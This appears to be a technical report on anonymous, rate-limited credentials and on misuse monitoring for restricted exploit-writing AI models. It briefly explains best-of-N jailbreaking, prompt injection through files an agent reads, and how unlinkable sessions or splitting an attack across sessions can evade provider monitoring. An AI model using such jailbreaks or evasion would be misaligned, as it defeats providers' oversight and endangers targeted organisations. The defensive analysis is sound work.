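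*Non-Transferable Anonymous Tokens by Secret Binding* (Durak, Marco and Talayhan, 2024) takes a similar approach with one-time tokens. Each token is bound to a valuable "insurance secret" that a person must know to spend it, so a seller would have to give the buyer the secret.

Kretzler and Li (2025) found a way around this in *No Honor Among Crooks*. The seller can stay online and carry out the step that needs the secret, so the buyer never sees it. Kretzler and Li's own protocol makes selling this help as risky as selling the secret itself, because whenever a seller helps in this way, the buyer can steal the secret without the seller noticing. They call this property betrayability.

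This works only if the seller distrusts the buyer, so it would do little to stop a tester from lending access to her business partner or to a criminal group she belongs to. The secret also has to be worth something. It could be the key to a cryptocurrency deposit of $5,000, but the issuer would have to check that the money stays there, and the rule would exclude researchers who can't spare it. No standard includes either design yet, so a scheme that starts now can't rely on them.

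### Three sessions a day

If a scheme can't prevent lending, it can at least limit how much a borrower gains from it. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes a credential that its holder can use anonymously at most $n$ times in each period. The allowance refreshes automatically when the next period begins.

A scheme could enforce a limit of three sessions a day with a nullifier, a one-time value that exposes reuse. The tester's credential contains a secret number $k$ that neither the issuer nor the provider knows. For each session, her software computes

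$$n = \mathrm{PRF}_k(\text{provider}, \text{day}, i), \qquad i \in \{1, 2, 3\}$$

A pseudorandom function (PRF) always gives the same output for the same inputs, but the outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know $k$. The tester sends $n$ with a zero-knowledge proof that $k$ comes from a credential the issuer signed, that she used today's date and this provider's name, and that $i$ is 1, 2 or 3. The provider checks the proof and refuses any $n$ it has already seen that day.

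Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, give a function that fits this purpose:

$$n = \frac{1}{k+i} \cdot T$$

Here $T$ is a public point on an elliptic curve, which both sides compute by hashing the context (the provider and the day). Their draft starts $i$ at 0 instead of 1. Ordinary numbers can show the pattern if every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 101. Let $k = 20$, and let $T$ be 7 on Monday and 10 on Tuesday. In the first session $i = 1$, so $k + i = 21$. Dividing by 21 is the same as multiplying by 77, because $21 \times 77 = 1617$, which leaves a remainder of 1. Monday's first value is therefore $77 \times 7 = 539$, which leaves a remainder of 34.

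| | $i = 1$ | $i = 2$ | $i = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday ($T = 7$) | 34 | 60 | 53 |
| Tuesday ($T = 10$) | 63 | 28 | 18 |

After three sessions on Monday, the tester has used the values 34, 60 and 53. For a fourth session she has to repeat one of them, and the provider will refuse the repeated value. She could compute a new value with $i = 4$, which gives 55, but couldn't prove that $i$ is at most 3. Tuesday's values don't match Monday's, so the provider can't connect the two days. It also can't tell whether Monday's three sessions came from one tester or three.

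Her nine friends would now have to share three sessions a day with her at each provider. They would also have to coordinate, because if two of them used $i = 1$ on Monday, the provider would see 34 twice. It would know that somebody had reused a credential, though not whose it was.

Some designs also expose the person who reuses a value. In each session, the tester sends $s = d + cr$, where $d$ is a number that identifies her, $c$ is the provider's fresh challenge and $r$ is a hidden number fixed by the day and $i$. A single $s$ reveals nothing about $d$, because $r$ masks it. If $d = 50$ and $r = 8$, a challenge of 3 gives 74 and a challenge of 5 gives 90. Anyone who sees both sessions can divide the difference between the results, 16, by the difference between the challenges, 2, to find $r$ and then recover $d$. Earlier electronic cash schemes traced people who spent a coin twice while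 keeping honest payers anonymous, according to *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (2026).

This penalty seems too harsh for vetted professionals. If the tester restores her laptop from a backup, its counter may go back to 1 and repeat a value by accident. The provider should refuse the repeated session and take no further action.

### The end of the IETF's draft

The Privacy Pass working group of the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, adopted a proposal for anonymous rate-limited credentials (ARC) in October 2025. The group stopped developing it on 22 July 2026 because it had been unable to produce an attractive version with post-quantum unlinkability, according to the document history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026). The draft expired on 3 September.

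In the small-number example above, someone who can divide Monday's values by 7 and invert the results gets 21, 22 and 23. Dividing Tuesday's values by 10 and inverting the results gives the same three numbers, so all six sessions came from the same credential. With curve points, that division means solving the discrete logarithm problem, which a quantum computer could do with values that a provider had stored.

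As Patton notes in *Late binding with PQ privacy* (2026), blind RSA tokens don't have this problem. They also offer a simpler way to enforce the same limit. Each night, the issuer gives the tester three blind tokens, each good for one session and valid only the next day, so she can't start a fourth session. For one provider and 10,000 holders, the issuer would sign about 11 million tokens a year, which is a light load for a server. However, the tester has to contact the issuer every day, and a token is easier to give away than a key locked in a chip.

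Engineers from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare are working on a successor. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) set out several possible methods in *MoLE Protocols*, a July draft that they submitted as individuals and describe as unfinished. In one method, the credential contains a hidden counter. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) explains that the website checks that the counter is high enough, changes it and returns an updated credential without learning the number. The tester could start each day with three credits and spend one on each session.

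### Withdrawing a credential

An issuer may need to withdraw a credential because it was stolen, the evidence behind it turned out to be false, or its holder has died. We can compare the three main methods of withdrawal using an example scheme with 10,000 holders and 200 withdrawals a year, or about four a week.

| | Daily expiry | Status list, updated hourly | Accumulator, updated hourly |
|---|---|---|---|
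| Longest delay | 24 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Data leaked | The issuer sees who renews | The provider can track the holder by her place in the list, unless she hides it | Only that her credential is still valid |
| Work for the holder | One renewal a day | None, or a proof each session if she hides her place | About four updates a week and a proof each session |
| Size | 3.65 million credentials a year | A 1,250-byte list | A 384-byte value |

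**Short expiry** needs no list. The issuer signs a new credential for each holder every day and withdraws a holder's access by no longer signing new ones. For 10,000 holders, this means one signature about every nine seconds. If the tester renewed only on days when she worked, the issuer would learn her schedule, so her software should renew every night whether or not she works. An issuer that went offline for a day would lock everyone out. Making each credential valid for two days would avoid that but double the longest delay before a withdrawal takes effect.

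**A status list** has one bit for each credential, 0 for valid and 1 for withdrawn. Ten thousand bits fit in 1,250 bytes, so the provider can download the whole list every hour without telling the issuer which entry it is checking. But the tester has to tell the provider the position of her bit, which identifies her as surely as a serial number. She can avoid this by using a zero-knowledge proof to show that her bit is 0 without revealing its position, but the method then loses much of its simplicity.

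She could also prove that her credential isn't on a list of withdrawn ones. *PEREA* (2008) reports that an early system of this kind needed 1.68 seconds of the provider's computing time and 431.8 kilobytes of data to check one user against 1,600 entries. Both figures grow roughly in proportion to the length of the list, so 200 entries would take about 0.2 seconds and 54 kilobytes, and less time on today's computers.

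**An accumulator** compresses the whole set of valid credentials into one number. Suppose there are three credentials, and the issuer gives them the prime numbers 3, 5 and 7. It publishes

$$A = 2^{3 \times 5 \times 7} = 2^{105}$$

The tester's credential is number 5. She also keeps a number called a witness, $w = 2^{3 \times 7} = 2^{21}$, whose exponent leaves out her own prime. Raising the witness to the power 5 gives $2^{105}$, which shows that 5 is in the set. A real system publishes only the remainder after division by a very large number, so that nobody can work backwards to invent a witness. The tester proves in zero knowledge that she has a prime and a witness that fit the published value, without revealing either.

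When the issuer withdraws number 7, it publishes $A' = 2^{15}$. The tester's old witness no longer fits, but she can repair it herself. Since $3 \times 5 - 2 \times 7 = 1$, she computes

$$w' = \frac{(A')^3}{w^2} = \frac{2^{45}}{2^{42}} = 2^3$$

and $(2^3)^5 = 2^{15}$, as required. The holder of number 7 can't do the same, because no two multiples of 7 differ by 1. After a month away, the tester would have about 17 such repairs to make, which her software could finish in well under a second. As with daily renewal, it should download the updates on a fixed schedule.

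Withdrawing a credential can also reveal its past uses. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2014) treats the uses of a revoked credential as linkable by definition. For example, if the tester's laptop were stolen, she might send the provider a backup copy of $k$ so that it could block every value computed from $k$. But the provider could then also compute all 1,095 values she might have used there in the past year and pick out her sessions from its logs. Expiry and accumulators avoid this because neither requires revealing $k$.

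Daily expiry is the best starting point for a scheme of this size. Together with the limit on sessions, it also restricts how much a thief can use a stolen credential. If the tester reports the loss on the same day, the thief gets at most three sessions at each provider before the credential expires at midnight. With weekly expiry, the thief could get 21. The provider should also end every session by a fixed time, because an open session doesn't close when the credential expires.

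### One person, one credential

The tester could exceed a limit of three sessions a day if she can get five credentials. One issuer can avoid giving her more than one by checking her passport against its own records, but she could still go to another issuer.

In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which let someone prove online that they are a real person without revealing who they are. Each issuer gives an eligible person at most one credential, but someone who enrols with three issuers gets three.

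Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, applies a similar idea to the identity data that EU member states are putting in digital wallets. Each state has to make this data unique to one person. A person shows it once to an issuer and receives a fixed number of blind tokens for the period, which any participating website will accept. The number of separate visitors that a person $p$ can appear to be on site $s$ in period $e$ is at most

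$$N(p, s, e) \le \sum_{i \in I_s} k_i$$

where $I_s$ is the set of issuers that the site accepts and $k_i$ is the number of tokens from issuer $i$. If an AI provider accepted three issuers and each gave out three tokens a day, one person could open nine sessions. The design makes no attempt to stop people from enrolling with several issuers. It only makes the total predictable.

A person could still exceed that total, because issuers count tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates, and current plans require wallets to let people hold several pseudonyms at the same issuer. Someone with two at each of the three issuers could open 18 sessions. Porcelli says the limit will hold only when wallets restrict each person to one pseudonym, which the EU's framework requires in principle but its current design doesn't support.

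The ideal version has no issuers. The wallet computes one value from the state's identity data, the website and the period, and proves that it did so correctly. A scheme for restricted AI could use its own name in place of the website. The tester would then produce the same value at every issuer, and the issuers could compare values and refuse her second application without sharing her name. This check would still miss someone with identity data from two countries, because each state guarantees uniqueness only within its own borders. The EU's specifications for zero-knowledge proofs also leave out pseudonyms for now.

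Until then, issuers could keep a joint register of applicants, indexed by a cryptographic fingerprint of each person's full name, date of birth and place of birth. This would catch most repeat applications. They shouldn't use passport numbers as the index, since a dual national has two. A separate organisation should hold a secret key that goes into every fingerprint. Otherwise, an issuer could guess a researcher's details and check whether she was on the register. Some applicants will match by coincidence, and some repeat applicants will be missed because their names are spelled differently, so a person has to review the doubtful cases.

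None of this stops a legitimate holder from selling access to their credential. Porcelli cites Idena, a network that verified people by having them solve tests at the same moment. By May 2022, 23 organisers controlled at least about 40% of its accounts, and most of these organisers at best paid the participants for access to their keys. A security professional has more to lose than those participants did, but access to an exploit-writing model is probably worth more to a buyer than an Idena account.

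### When a software agent calls the model

The tester may want a software agent to send requests to the restricted model overnight, when she is asleep and can't touch a security key for each session. If she copies her credential to the agent's server, anyone who breaks into the server can take it. The agent will also read files from the systems it tests, and one of those files might contain instructions written to trick it into revealing its secrets.

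If a professional lets an AI agent use her credential, the provider can't tell, because the agent's proof looks the same as hers. Adler and his colleagues recognised that someone might hand a verified account to an AI agent, and Porcelli accepts this as long as the agent's use counts against its owner's allowance. Mozilla likewise suggests that an agent could carry its user's credentials. The user would be responsible for what the agent does, and websites would give it no more access than she has.

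It would be safer to give the agent something narrower than the credential. *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer part 2* (2026) describes tokens that carry a short text, such as a website's address and a date, which the user writes when she collects them. The issuer doesn't see the text, and nobody can change it afterwards. If the tester wrote the provider's address and tonight's date, a thief who took the token from her agent could use it only with that provider and only tonight.

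A nullifier scheme can do something similar. Before the tester goes to bed, her device makes the proof for one of her three sessions and includes a temporary public key belonging to the agent. The provider accepts requests signed with the matching secret key until the session ends. The agent never has $k$ or the credential, so if everything it holds leaks, a thief can use only the rest of that session. But the session has to last all night, which gives the thief more time than a session of an hour or two would.

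Agents often pass part of a job to other agents, but the available designs don't combine delegation, anonymity and a limit on use. *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* compares several. Delegatable anonymous credentials let each holder pass on narrower rights without giving a name, but don't limit how often they are used. Electronic cash limits use but can't be delegated. The paper's own token combines delegation with a limit, but the issuer can link its use to the person who collected it, and its anonymous version can't be delegated. For now, the tester would have to use another of her three sessions for each additional agent.

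A limit on sessions also restricts software much less than it restricts people. A person might type 30 prompts an hour, while an agent could send thousands. Porcelli calculates a person's maximum use by multiplying the number of sessions, the length of each session and the rate of requests. With three eight-hour sessions and 60 requests an hour, the tester and her agents could send 1,440 requests a day. The provider can enforce that cap without knowing who or what is sending the requests.

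*Anonymous Bot Authentication*, an IETF draft from April 2026, relied on the abandoned ARC design. It offered a separate rate limit for each agent but no way to block a particular agent or audit its behaviour.

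## Detecting and punishing misuse by users who are not named

A cap on requests limits how much one person can do with a restricted model, but someone still has to notice when a user with valid access is breaking into a company. The provider currently does this by scanning what approved users type, and its staff read some of it. Hiding a penetration tester's name at sign-in would therefore protect her privacy less than it seems to, because the provider would still have a copy of her work.

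### Why providers keep the prompts

Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its Cyber Verification Program, though some organisations are exempt. By default, the programme also requires that human reviewers can examine whatever the automated systems flag. If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

Since June 2026 a similar rule has applied to commercial users of Anthropic's most capable models, again with exemptions for some organisations. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days and then deletes them, unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires otherwise. Employees can't read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

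Anthropic's reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of at least one success. An espionage campaign is harder to spot because its parts can all look like ordinary work. The attacker might map a network on Monday, write a login script on Wednesday and sort documents on Friday. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

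Unlinkable sessions would remove some of this evidence. A provider that stored prompts with no user identifier could still find 300 near-identical ones by comparing the text, but it would have much more trouble connecting the network map, the script and the documents. It also couldn't notice that a thief was behaving unlike the credential's owner, since it would have no history of the owner's behavior. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for how many cases it caught only by linking sessions, so it's hard to say how much detection would suffer.

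### Leaving the data with the customer

Many banks, law firms and hospitals can't easily let a supplier keep their prompts. An organisation that Anthropic has exempted from data retention keeps that exemption in the cyber programme, but only for internal work. For others, Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers. The customer can store the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of the traffic and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic has said it will open this option to eligible members of the cyber programme, and its *API and data retention* now lists the option among the arrangements the company offers.

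OpenAI took a different approach, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across related sessions while the content stays encrypted or on the customer's own machines. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. It can act on this information alone, and customers can choose to share the content if they appeal.

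OpenAI's version would be easier to adapt to unnamed users. Anthropic's version relies on the customer to investigate itself, which is reasonable for a bank with a security department. But if the customer were a one-person testing firm, the flag would go to the person suspected of misuse. With OpenAI's version, the provider could suspend an account known only as user 7741 after a severe alert, without reading any code belonging to that user's client.

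The protection has limits. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders couldn't check the central claim until OpenAI published the technical details. OpenAI has since issued a white paper. OpenAI also reserves the right, after written notice, to keep a particular customer's flagged content and have staff read it if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, the engineer who leads this work at OpenAI, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are a challenge because a customer who has checked one version of the scanning software has to trust the next one too.

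Neither arrangement covers people on consumer plans, whose prompts both companies keep. The tester could apply to Anthropic on such a plan, but she would have less control over her data than a bank does. A professional association could fill the gap by storing its members' encrypted logs and receiving the flags about them, much as a bank's security department does for its staff.

### One pseudonym for each provider

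The least disruptive change to current practice would be to keep the monitoring and replace the name with a provider-specific pseudonym. The tester's software can compute one from the secret number $k$ in her credential:

$$P = k \cdot H(\text{provider})$$

Here $H$ turns the provider's name into a point on an elliptic curve. She also proves in zero knowledge that $k$ comes from a credential the issuer signed. A provider sees the same $P$ every time she uses its service, so it can ban that $P$. Another provider sees a different point, and the two providers can't link the points without breaking the cryptography.

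A passkey also gives her a separate identity at each provider, but she could escape a ban by buying a new security key and registering again. She can't change $P$ so easily, because it is derived from her credential. For bans to last, $k$ must stay the same when the credential is renewed. An issuer that signs new credentials every day should make her prove that the new one contains the same hidden $k$ as the old one. If she loses her device and needs a new $k$, all her bans disappear, so the issuer should limit how often it replaces a lost $k$.

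As with any pseudonym, though, the provider builds up a history that one careless prompt could tie to her name. A compromise is to add the month to the hash's inputs, so that her pseudonym changes each month. The provider could then link about 30 days of sessions, which is how long Anthropic keeps prompts now. It would miss a slower attack, and one that ran over the end of a month would look like the work of two people. A ban would also lapse when the pseudonym changed, unless users could prove that they weren't banned under an earlier one.

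### Proving "I am not banned"

An anonymous blocklist provides this proof. In each session, the tester's software picks a random number $n$ and leaves the provider a tag $t = \mathrm{PRF}_k(n)$, using the same kind of pseudorandom function as the limit on daily sessions. If the provider later decides that the session was abusive, it adds the pair $(n, t)$ to a public list. At every later sign-in, she has to prove that

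$$\mathrm{PRF}_k(n_j) \neq t_j \quad \text{for every pair } (n_j, t_j) \text{ on the list.}$$

Users can prove that they left none of the listed tags, unless they left one. The provider never learns whom it has banned, or whether ten listed tags came from ten people or one.

In simple versions, the work grows in proportion to the list's length. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation* (Rosenberg, 2024) presents a faster system, SNARKBlock, in which the provider's checking time grows only with the logarithm of that length. Going from a thousand entries to a million roughly doubles the checking time instead of multiplying it by a thousand. The user's software keeps its proofs about the old parts of the list, makes new ones only for recent entries and combines them all into one short proof. It disguises this proof each time, so the provider can't recognise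 one that the user has shown before.

Websites can also combine their blocklists with those of other sites. AI companies could use this to keep out people banned by a competitor, but a mistaken ban would then shut the tester out of the other companies too. She should be able to appeal by proving that a listed tag is hers, which would link her to that session and no other.

A plain blocklist allows only a full ban. Rosenberg's dissertation also describes zk-promises, in which the credential contains a hidden record such as a reputation score. In each session, the user gives the provider a callback, a one-time permission to change that record later. If a reviewer finds on Thursday that something was wrong with Monday's session, the provider can use Monday's callback to deduct points or impose a week's ban. The user can't ignore the change, because her software has to apply it before she can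 make further valid proofs. Proving a good reputation takes less than a second.

Reputation scores recover some of the evidence that unlinkability removes. Suppose a user loses one point for each suspicious session and is suspended after losing three. The provider can stop someone after three suspicious sessions without knowing that they belonged to the same person. But this works only if each session looks suspicious on its own. The spy who mapped a network, wrote a script and sorted some documents in separate sessions might not lose any points.

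The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) has built a practical system with similar parts. OONI collects measurements of internet censorship from volunteers, some of whom would be in danger if their government identified them. It needs to know which measurements to trust without being able to track volunteers across networks. Each installation of its app has a credential containing a secret number, the installation's age and a count of the measurements it has submitted. The app multiplies the secret by a value for the network, which gives the installation one pseudonym on a home connection and another at work.

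When the app submits a measurement, it proves that its age and measurement count fall within broad ranges, such as more than a week and more than 1,000 measurements. OONI then issues a new credential with the count raised by one, without seeing the count. The ranges are broad because an exact age and count could single out one volunteer. OONI announced that the system would ship in the next major release of its app.

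An AI provider could use the same method to reserve its riskiest functions for credentials with a long, clean record. A false measurement sent to OONI does less damage than a working exploit, but OONI has more trouble stopping users from starting afresh. An issuer that checks passports can refuse a second credential, whereas anyone can reinstall OONI's app, so OONI has to limit new registrations by other means.

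### Opening a name with three keys out of five

A ban keeps someone out but doesn't help the police find them. The FBI was able to follow the ransomware attacker Ryan Goldberg abroad because it had his name. Identity escrow would give investigators a name in such cases while keeping it from the provider the rest of the time.

In each session, the tester sends an encrypted copy of the reference number the issuer has on file for her, with a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted number is the one the issuer signed. Without the proof, she could encrypt a made-up number. The encryption uses fresh randomness every time, so the copies don't link her sessions. Five independent organisations each hold a share of the decryption key, and any three together can decrypt a copy.

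The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the method for splitting the key in 1979. The secret key $s$ becomes the first term of a quadratic:

$$f(x) = s + ax + bx^2$$

Holder number $i$ receives $f(i)$. Three points determine a quadratic, but two don't. To see this with small numbers, let $s = 42$, $a = 17$ and $b = 5$, and replace every result by its remainder after division by 101. The five shares are 64, 96, 37, 89 and 50. The first three holders can recover the key, because for any quadratic

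$$s = 3f(1) - 3f(2) + f(3) = 192 - 288 + 37 = -59,$$

and adding 101 gives 42. Other groups of three use different multipliers. If only the first two holders cooperate, they know that $s$ is $f(3) - 96$, but $f(3)$ could be any number from 0 to 100. Each possibility gives a different key, so they have learned nothing.

The holders shouldn't assemble the key, since anyone who had it could decrypt every user's reference number. They can instead apply their shares directly to one encrypted copy, which consists of two curve points, $R = r \cdot G$ and $C = M + r \cdot (s \cdot G)$. Here $M$ is the encoded reference number, $r$ is the random number for that session and $G$ is a public point. Each holder returns $f(i) \cdot R$. Combining three of these results with the same multipliers gives $s \cdot R$, and subtracting that from $C$ leaves $M$. The key never exists in one place, provided that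 the holders also generated their shares jointly.

For the tester's scheme, the five might be a professional body for penetration testers, a civil-liberties organisation, a university ethics office, a retired judge and an incident-response team from a country other than the provider's. The provider shouldn't hold a share, because it is the one asking for the name. The issuer isn't one of the five, but it has to look up the number they recover, so revealing a name takes four parties. The reference number also protects the user if someone breaks the encryption years later, as long as the issuer has deleted its file by then.

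Suppose each of five holders has a 90% chance of being reachable on a given day and a 5% chance of being bribed or coerced at some point. At least three will be reachable 99% of the time, and the chance that three or more are bribed or coerced is about 0.12%. A single holder would be reachable only 90% of the time and would be more than forty times as likely to be bribed or coerced. The calculation assumes that the holders fail independently, which would not be true of five organisations in one country.

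The scheme also needs a published standard for revealing a user's name, such as evidence of an attack on an identifiable victim. A flagged prompt shouldn't be enough, since penetration testers will produce flagged prompts every week. The holders should publish how many names they reveal, but if three of them and the issuer secretly agreed to reveal a tester's name, the tester couldn't find out.

### Paying in advance without an account

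The provider also needs payment, and a bank card would undo the anonymity of the sign-in. Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, propose prepaid credits for AI models that the provider can't link to a customer or to each other. (Vitalik Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.) The user deposits money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds funds under fixed rules. With each request, she sends a zero-knowledge proof that she has enough credit left:

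$$(i+1) \cdot C_{\max} \le D + R$$

where $i$ is the number of earlier requests, $C_{\max}$ is the most that one request can cost, $D$ is her deposit and $R$ is the total of her refunds. If she deposits $100 and a request costs at most 20 cents, she can make 500 requests. If those turn out to cost 5 cents each, she gets $75 back in refunds, enough for another 375.

The design has separate penalties for two kinds of abuse. A user who spends the same credit on two different requests reveals enough for others to work out her secret key, and anyone who does can claim her deposit. She also puts up a second sum, called the policy stake, which the provider can have destroyed if she breaks its rules, for example by asking for help with a weapon. The provider can't keep this money, so it gains nothing from a false accusation. A public record lists each penalty, with optional evidence, so outsiders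 can see how often a provider uses this power.

The penalty is incomplete because the provider gives the contract only a one-time value from the offending request, which by design doesn't show whose stake to reduce. The contract could instead require each user to prove, before she withdraws her stake, that none of her requests is on the list of penalised ones. A $1,000 stake also wouldn't deter a ransomware gang that expects to extort a million dollars, so a provider would still need the credential to establish eligibility and a blocklist to enforce bans.

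The discussion below the proposal shows how easily such a system can leak. In an alternative version, the user sent the server the same encrypted balance that the server had signed after her previous request. A former Hugging Face engineer wrote a short simulation that used this value to recover each user's entire chain of requests. Crapis then added a step that disguises the balance each time. Another reply to *ZK API Usage Credits* noted that the deposit is a public transaction, which can be traced to a name through a cryptocurrency exchange's identity checks.

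Blind tokens could do the same job without a blockchain. The tester could buy a month's supply from the issuer by card. The issuer would know she was a customer, but neither the issuer nor the provider could tell which sessions she had paid for.

### What identifies a user anyway

Even a perfect credential and an anonymous payment leave other clues, many of them in the work itself.

| Clue | How it can identify the tester | Partial remedy |
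|---|---|---|
| Payment | A card has her name on it, and a crypto deposit may lead to one | Buy blind tokens in bulk |
| Network address | Her internet company knows which customer used it | Connect through a relay that many people share |
| Writing style | Her wording and coding habits recur from session to session | Rewrite prompts with a model on her own machine |
| Client names | They appear in server names, logs and file paths | Replace them with placeholders |
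| Code under test | Few people have permission to test a private program | Send only the function in question |

The remedies can conflict with a provider's security rules. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that access to GPT-6 Cyber through the developer interface requires IP allowlisting by default, so the model accepts requests only from network addresses the customer has registered. This makes a stolen key much less useful, but it ties every request to a registered address. A relay with fixed addresses might satisfy the security rule and protect users' privacy, though a thief who could use the relay would also pass the check.

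Removing names from prompts doesn't help much if the remaining text is distinctive. One participant in the credits discussion called the problem unsolvable, because a long-term user's prompts will eventually reveal who they are. Another cited research that matches anonymous texts to authors among tens of thousands of candidates, but argued that hiding payments is still worthwhile, just as people encrypt web traffic even though websites can recognise their browsers. That is right about payments, but hiding them doesn't help the tester if the provider reads and stores everything she writes.

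Running the model in protected hardware that keeps prompts from the provider would address this more directly, but a server could still measure how long a prompt takes to process and how long the answer is. The engineer who found the balance leak argued that a server could use these measurements to group requests by user. He suggested making everyone choose from a few standard input and output sizes, so that many requests look the same. He estimated that this would add 20 to 40% to the cost because users would pay for output they didn't need.

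### Should every use be traceable?

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that access should become narrower and more conditional as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. They accept anonymous use only in the lowest of three tiers, which covers deliberately limited models for education. Users of the middle tier would have to identify themselves, at least for its more capable systems. The top tier covers systems at or near the frontier. Vetted organisations would get access to these systems with identity checks and full logging, so that every use can be traced to an accountable party. A restricted model that writes exploits would almost certainly belong in the top tier.

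Toh and Jain's case rests largely on what an operator can do after release. It can monitor a hosted model, slow down or cut off a user, and fix the safeguards, but it can do none of this with a model that people can download. This is a good argument for hosting dangerous models, but a provider can use most of these powers on a user it knows only by a pseudonym. It needs a name mainly to deter people who fear prosecution and to help the police afterwards, and holding the name in escrow could serve both purposes. Toh and Jain might still object, since they ask for identity and logging in the top tier. They also envisage organisations as that tier's users, which would exclude the tester whether or not she gave her name.

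The opposing view is that security researchers need protection from the provider. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring each query affects users' privacy directly, unlike monitoring a model's training. A penetration tester's query may reveal an unfixed flaw. Researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, so a prompt that a provider keeps for 30 days could be dangerous that whole time. The flaw may also be in the products of the provider or its business partners, or a friendly government may be using it.

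The second view justifies dividing up the records, but not removing all monitoring from a model that writes exploits, because secrecy would equally protect a researcher who collects flaws to sell. The provider could keep each user's monthly pseudonym and the alerts about it, while a professional association stored the encrypted prompts and the escrow holders controlled the means of identifying the user. A thief or official who got into one of these organisations would then not have a list of named researchers and the flaws they were working on. Testers shouldn't hold the only copy of their prompts, because a guilty user would delete them.

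## Getting a credential accepted in another country

A valid proof shows a provider that a particular issuer signed the tester's credential. If the issuer is an organisation in Lisbon that nobody at the US provider has heard of, the proof is of little use. The provider needs some reason to believe that the issuer checks people properly, and a remedy if it doesn't.

An issuer and an AI company could settle this in a contract, but 30 issuers and five AI companies would need 150 contracts to cover every pair. If they all joined a common scheme and each signed its rules once, they would need only 35 signatures.

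### Six steps to accepting a foreign issuer

The scheme must first compare assurance levels, the grades for how thoroughly an issuer checked someone. Countries define these levels differently. The EU has one scale (low, substantial, high) that covers both the identity check and the login. In the US, NIST grades identity proofing, login and the transfer of a login between organisations separately, with three levels for each. British guidance scores an identity check on five measures, such as the strength of the document, and several combinations of scores can reach the same level of confidence.

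The safe rule is to round down. If $\text{Req}(L)$ is the set of things a level requires, a provider should treat foreign level $f$ as equal to its own level $h$ only if

$$\text{Req}(h) \subseteq \text{Req}(f)$$

NIST's top proofing level requires the applicant to meet a trained agent on site and give a biometric sample. An EU country's ID scheme can reach "high", the EU's top level, without such a meeting. The provider should therefore treat an EU "high" as NIST's middle level unless it knows more about the identity check. The EU and the US published a comparison of their levels in 2023, but neither formally accepts the other's as equivalent.

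These scales grade evidence of identity, not of occupation. An issuer might check a passport thoroughly but never verify the exam certificate that comes with it, so the scheme needs a separate grade for professional evidence. That grade might distinguish a result that the examining body confirmed from one that the issuer only saw on paper.

The parties then have to agree what each attribute means. "Certified penetration tester" could mean someone who passed a day-long practical exam in one country and a multiple-choice test in another. The scheme can publish its definition at a fixed web address, with a version number, and have issuers put that address in the credential. For the tester's tier, the definition would be the eligibility rule, which requires a checked identity and either a recent attack exam or two credited vulnerabilities. When the rule changes, all issuers should switch on the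 same day, because the last holder of an old version would be easy to recognise.

Once the definitions are settled, the scheme's operator can publish a signed trusted list. Each entry gives an issuer's name, its public key and the attributes it may sign. A university, for example, might be allowed to confirm who works there but not who passed another body's exam. Each provider's software downloads the list regularly.

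A longer list of accepted issuers admits more people but adds risk. Porcelli points out that if one issuer signs credentials without checking anyone, every site that accepts them is exposed until that issuer's key is removed from the list. If each of 30 issuers independently has a 2% chance of failing badly in a given year, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.98^{30}$, or about 45%.

Auditors therefore have to examine issuers before the scheme lists them and periodically afterwards. As well as reading the issuer's written procedure, they should review a sample of past decisions and send in test applicants with false evidence.

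Holding an issuer liable is harder across a border, because a California court's judgment may be difficult to enforce against a small association in Lisbon. The scheme can name an arbitrator in its rules and require each issuer to carry insurance that covers failures to follow the procedure.

Finally, bad news has to travel. Daily expiry limits how long a withdrawn credential keeps working, but only once the issuer knows there is a problem:

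$$\text{longest delay} = \text{time until the issuer hears} + \text{life of the credential}$$

If an employer reports departures once a month, a former employee could keep renewing a one-day credential and using it for up to 32 days. The scheme should therefore set deadlines for examining bodies and employers as well as for issuers.

### What the EU, UK and US frameworks provide

The EU's eIDAS rules require each member state to offer a digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds signed documents. The UK certifies private companies that check identities and attributes, under a trust framework that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put into law. In the US, federal agencies must follow NIST's guidelines, which others use as a reference, and states issue mobile driving licences.

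| Step | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance levels | Low, substantial, high (wallets need high) | Low, medium, high, very high | Three levels each for proofing, login and transfer |
| Meaning of attributes | Common format for identity data, with separate rules for other documents | Providers describe how they checked an attribute | Standard fields on driving licences |
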